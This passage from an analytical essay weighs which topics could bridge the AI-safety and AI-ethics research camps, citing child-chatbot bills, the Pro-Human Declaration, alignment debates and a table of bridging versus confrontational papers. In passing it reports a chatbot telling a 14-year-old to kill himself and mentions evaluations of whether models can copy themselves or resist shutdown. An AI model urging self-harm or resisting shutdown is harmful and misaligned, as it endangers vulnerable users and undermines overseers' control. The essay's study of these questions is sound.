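The present-harms side has also written its own bill. EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026) reports that more than 70 organisations support a model law EPIC wrote with Fairplay and the Consumer Federation of America. According to Fairplay, legislators introduced versions in seven states before one reached Congress.

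The camps can oppose the same measure while disagreeing about why chatbots harm children. An essay from Imagining the Digital Future argues that the flaws that led a chatbot to tell a 14-year-old to kill himself could also cause a catastrophe for civilization. An ethics researcher might say the company released a product without testing it properly, and the family should be able to sue. She could accept that the chatbot was hard to control without believing that future AI will be uncontrollable.

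Safety groups also have a practical reason to talk about children. Hardin (2026) reports for the Future of Life Institute, in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, that 77% of Americans polled agreed that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI. The institute had already announced a campaign costing up to $8 million to build support for AI regulation. A safety group may campaign on chatbots because it has learned that the issue matters, or only because voters care about it.

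Better data would help answer some of the remaining questions. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, recommends reviewing new laws after they take effect and adopting transparency rules that would build up evidence. But researchers can't ethically test a dangerous chatbot on suicidal teenagers. Child psychologists also know more about the subject than either camp.

### Concentrated power

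The Pro-Human Declaration opposes AI monopolies, government bailouts and undue corporate influence over regulation. Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who both fear losing control of AI, endorsed it. So did Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and co-founder of AI Now, although AI Now is not among the organisations that the declaration displays.

Its supporters wrote the text in person at several workshops, which required more cooperation than signing an open letter. But according to the Future of Life Institute, signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles. One supporter, the Project Liberty Institute, said the provisions on liability and competition still needed work. Those provisions would determine how much power the companies lose.

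The camps may want opposite things on concentrated power. A safety researcher might prefer to have only a few companies building advanced AI, because a regulator could watch all of them. An ethics researcher might see those companies as the main problem. The issue is therefore central for her but perhaps secondary for him, so learning is possible under the hypothesis. He would probably have to do most of it, since he has less to give up.

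### Topics likely to entrench both sides

A debate about the probability of extinction starts with the belief that divides the camps most. Bristow and colleagues report that people across the spectrum criticise the term "p(doom)" as subjective, alarmist and unscientific, and that some safety researchers have asked their peers to stop using it. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, even resolving one of the best cruxes would barely have narrowed the gap between the two sides.

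The camps could replace the question of whether AI will kill everyone with narrower ones, such as whether current models make it easier to carry out a biological attack. Researchers have already tried to measure this. A result would not settle the larger question, but each side could say beforehand what result it expected and what would surprise it.

Longtermism is even less suitable, because it is a deep core belief that no experiment can test. The camps can also avoid it more easily, since someone who fears that AI will kill people alive today does not need longtermism to justify that fear.

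### Whose values should AI follow?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that the two fields meet most directly on alignment, even though it should be a poor entry topic by the four criteria, because whether alignment is about control or justice is close to a core belief for both camps. About 31% of both the bridging and the confrontational papers address moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Reward modelling, which trains an AI on what people prefer, appears in 25% of bridging papers, 38% of confrontational ones and 10% of disengaged ones.

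Bridging papers typically apply a safety method to an ethical question, for example by using reward modelling to give a system a particular set of values. Confrontational papers question whether anyone can combine the values of people who disagree into a single target. Bristow and colleagues add that people who have been treated badly may learn to expect less, so a system trained on their stated preferences could preserve the injustice.

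The hypothesis can explain this split, because how to collect people's preferences is a secondary question, while whether a company has any right to combine them is much closer to the core. But this explanation comes after the fact. A fair test would first sort the questions by tier, then check whether papers on secondary questions were more likely to bridge the two camps.

The published percentages allow a rough comparison of subjects. They correspond to these numbers of papers:

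| Subject | Bridging papers | Confrontational papers | Share that build a bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and benchmarks | 29 | 11 | 73% |
| Limits of technical safeguards | 39 | 20 | 66% |
| How to frame catastrophe | 26 | 14 | 65% |
| Moral reasoning | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| Reward modelling | 15 | 12 | 56% |
| All papers that engage seriously | 59 | 32 | 65% |

If the hypothesis is right, evaluations should be near the top and papers on how to frame catastrophe should be among the most hostile. Evaluations are near the top, but the framing papers are exactly average. The differences are small enough to be chance, and one paper can appear in several rows. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 15 themes across the three rarer groups, and only openness and security differed significantly.

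There is no good evidence yet that a calmer topic makes researchers friendlier once they engage with the other field. The study has too few papers to rule out a moderate effect, and researchers can connect the two fields in a paper without learning from the other camp. The topic might also affect whether researchers engage with the other camp at all.

### Do easy topics avoid the real disagreement?

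A critic could object that the camps might agree about benchmarks for years and learn nothing about extinction or justice. The framework gives this objection some support, since people usually give up secondary beliefs to protect their core ones. The 163 papers support it too. Evaluations appear in 67% of the papers that combine both fields' concerns without discussing the other field's views, compared with 49% of bridging papers and 34% of confrontational ones. People may choose an easy topic because it lets them avoid the argument.

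Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh expect work on shared problems to bring the communities closer later, but they don't test this. It is more plausible for evaluations than for whistleblower protection. Researchers would use evaluations to find out whether an AI can copy itself or resist being shut down. Protecting whistleblowers doesn't in itself produce evidence about how dangerous AI is, although a whistleblower might provide some.

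Suppose the ethics researcher and the extinction-risk researcher agree this year on what a valid test of that ability would involve. If a model passes next year, the ethics researcher can't easily dismiss the result as hype, because she helped design the test. If models keep failing, the extinction-risk researcher will find it harder to call the test too crude. Neither result would settle whether AI will cause extinction, but each would give one of them a reason to reconsider. An entry topic is most useful when it produces this kind of evidence about the harder question.

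### Should the camps keep some of their conflict?

Some people oppose any attempt to bridge the divide, though Bristow and colleagues believe they are a minority. Their best argument is that confrontation can reveal whose interests a framing of the problem serves. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh agree that it can show whose evidence people treat as authoritative, who decides what counts as "real" safety work, and how money influences the debate. They also warn that bridging could weaken regulation, and that people might mistake a vague compromise for agreement.

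The dispute over California's ballot measure is a good example of useful conflict, although it was not between the two camps. OpenAI and Common Sense Media had stopped competing and found common ground. Critics then drew attention to the measure's limits on lawsuits and asked why a company facing such lawsuits should write the rules. If the critics had put good relations first, fewer people might have noticed those limits.

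The hypothesis also gives a reason to keep some conflict, since it predicts that rivals learn little when they have nothing to argue about. In the toy model, learning also falls when conflict drops below the middle of the scale. Most researchers in both camps already ignore the other field, and they may need a sharper disagreement before they pay attention.

People are more likely to learn from an opponent who challenges their position than from one who challenges their motives. An ethics researcher may be right about her opponent's motives, for example if he is paid by a company that would benefit from his proposal, and then she has good reason to say so. But she can usually show whose interests a proposal serves without proving what anyone intended.
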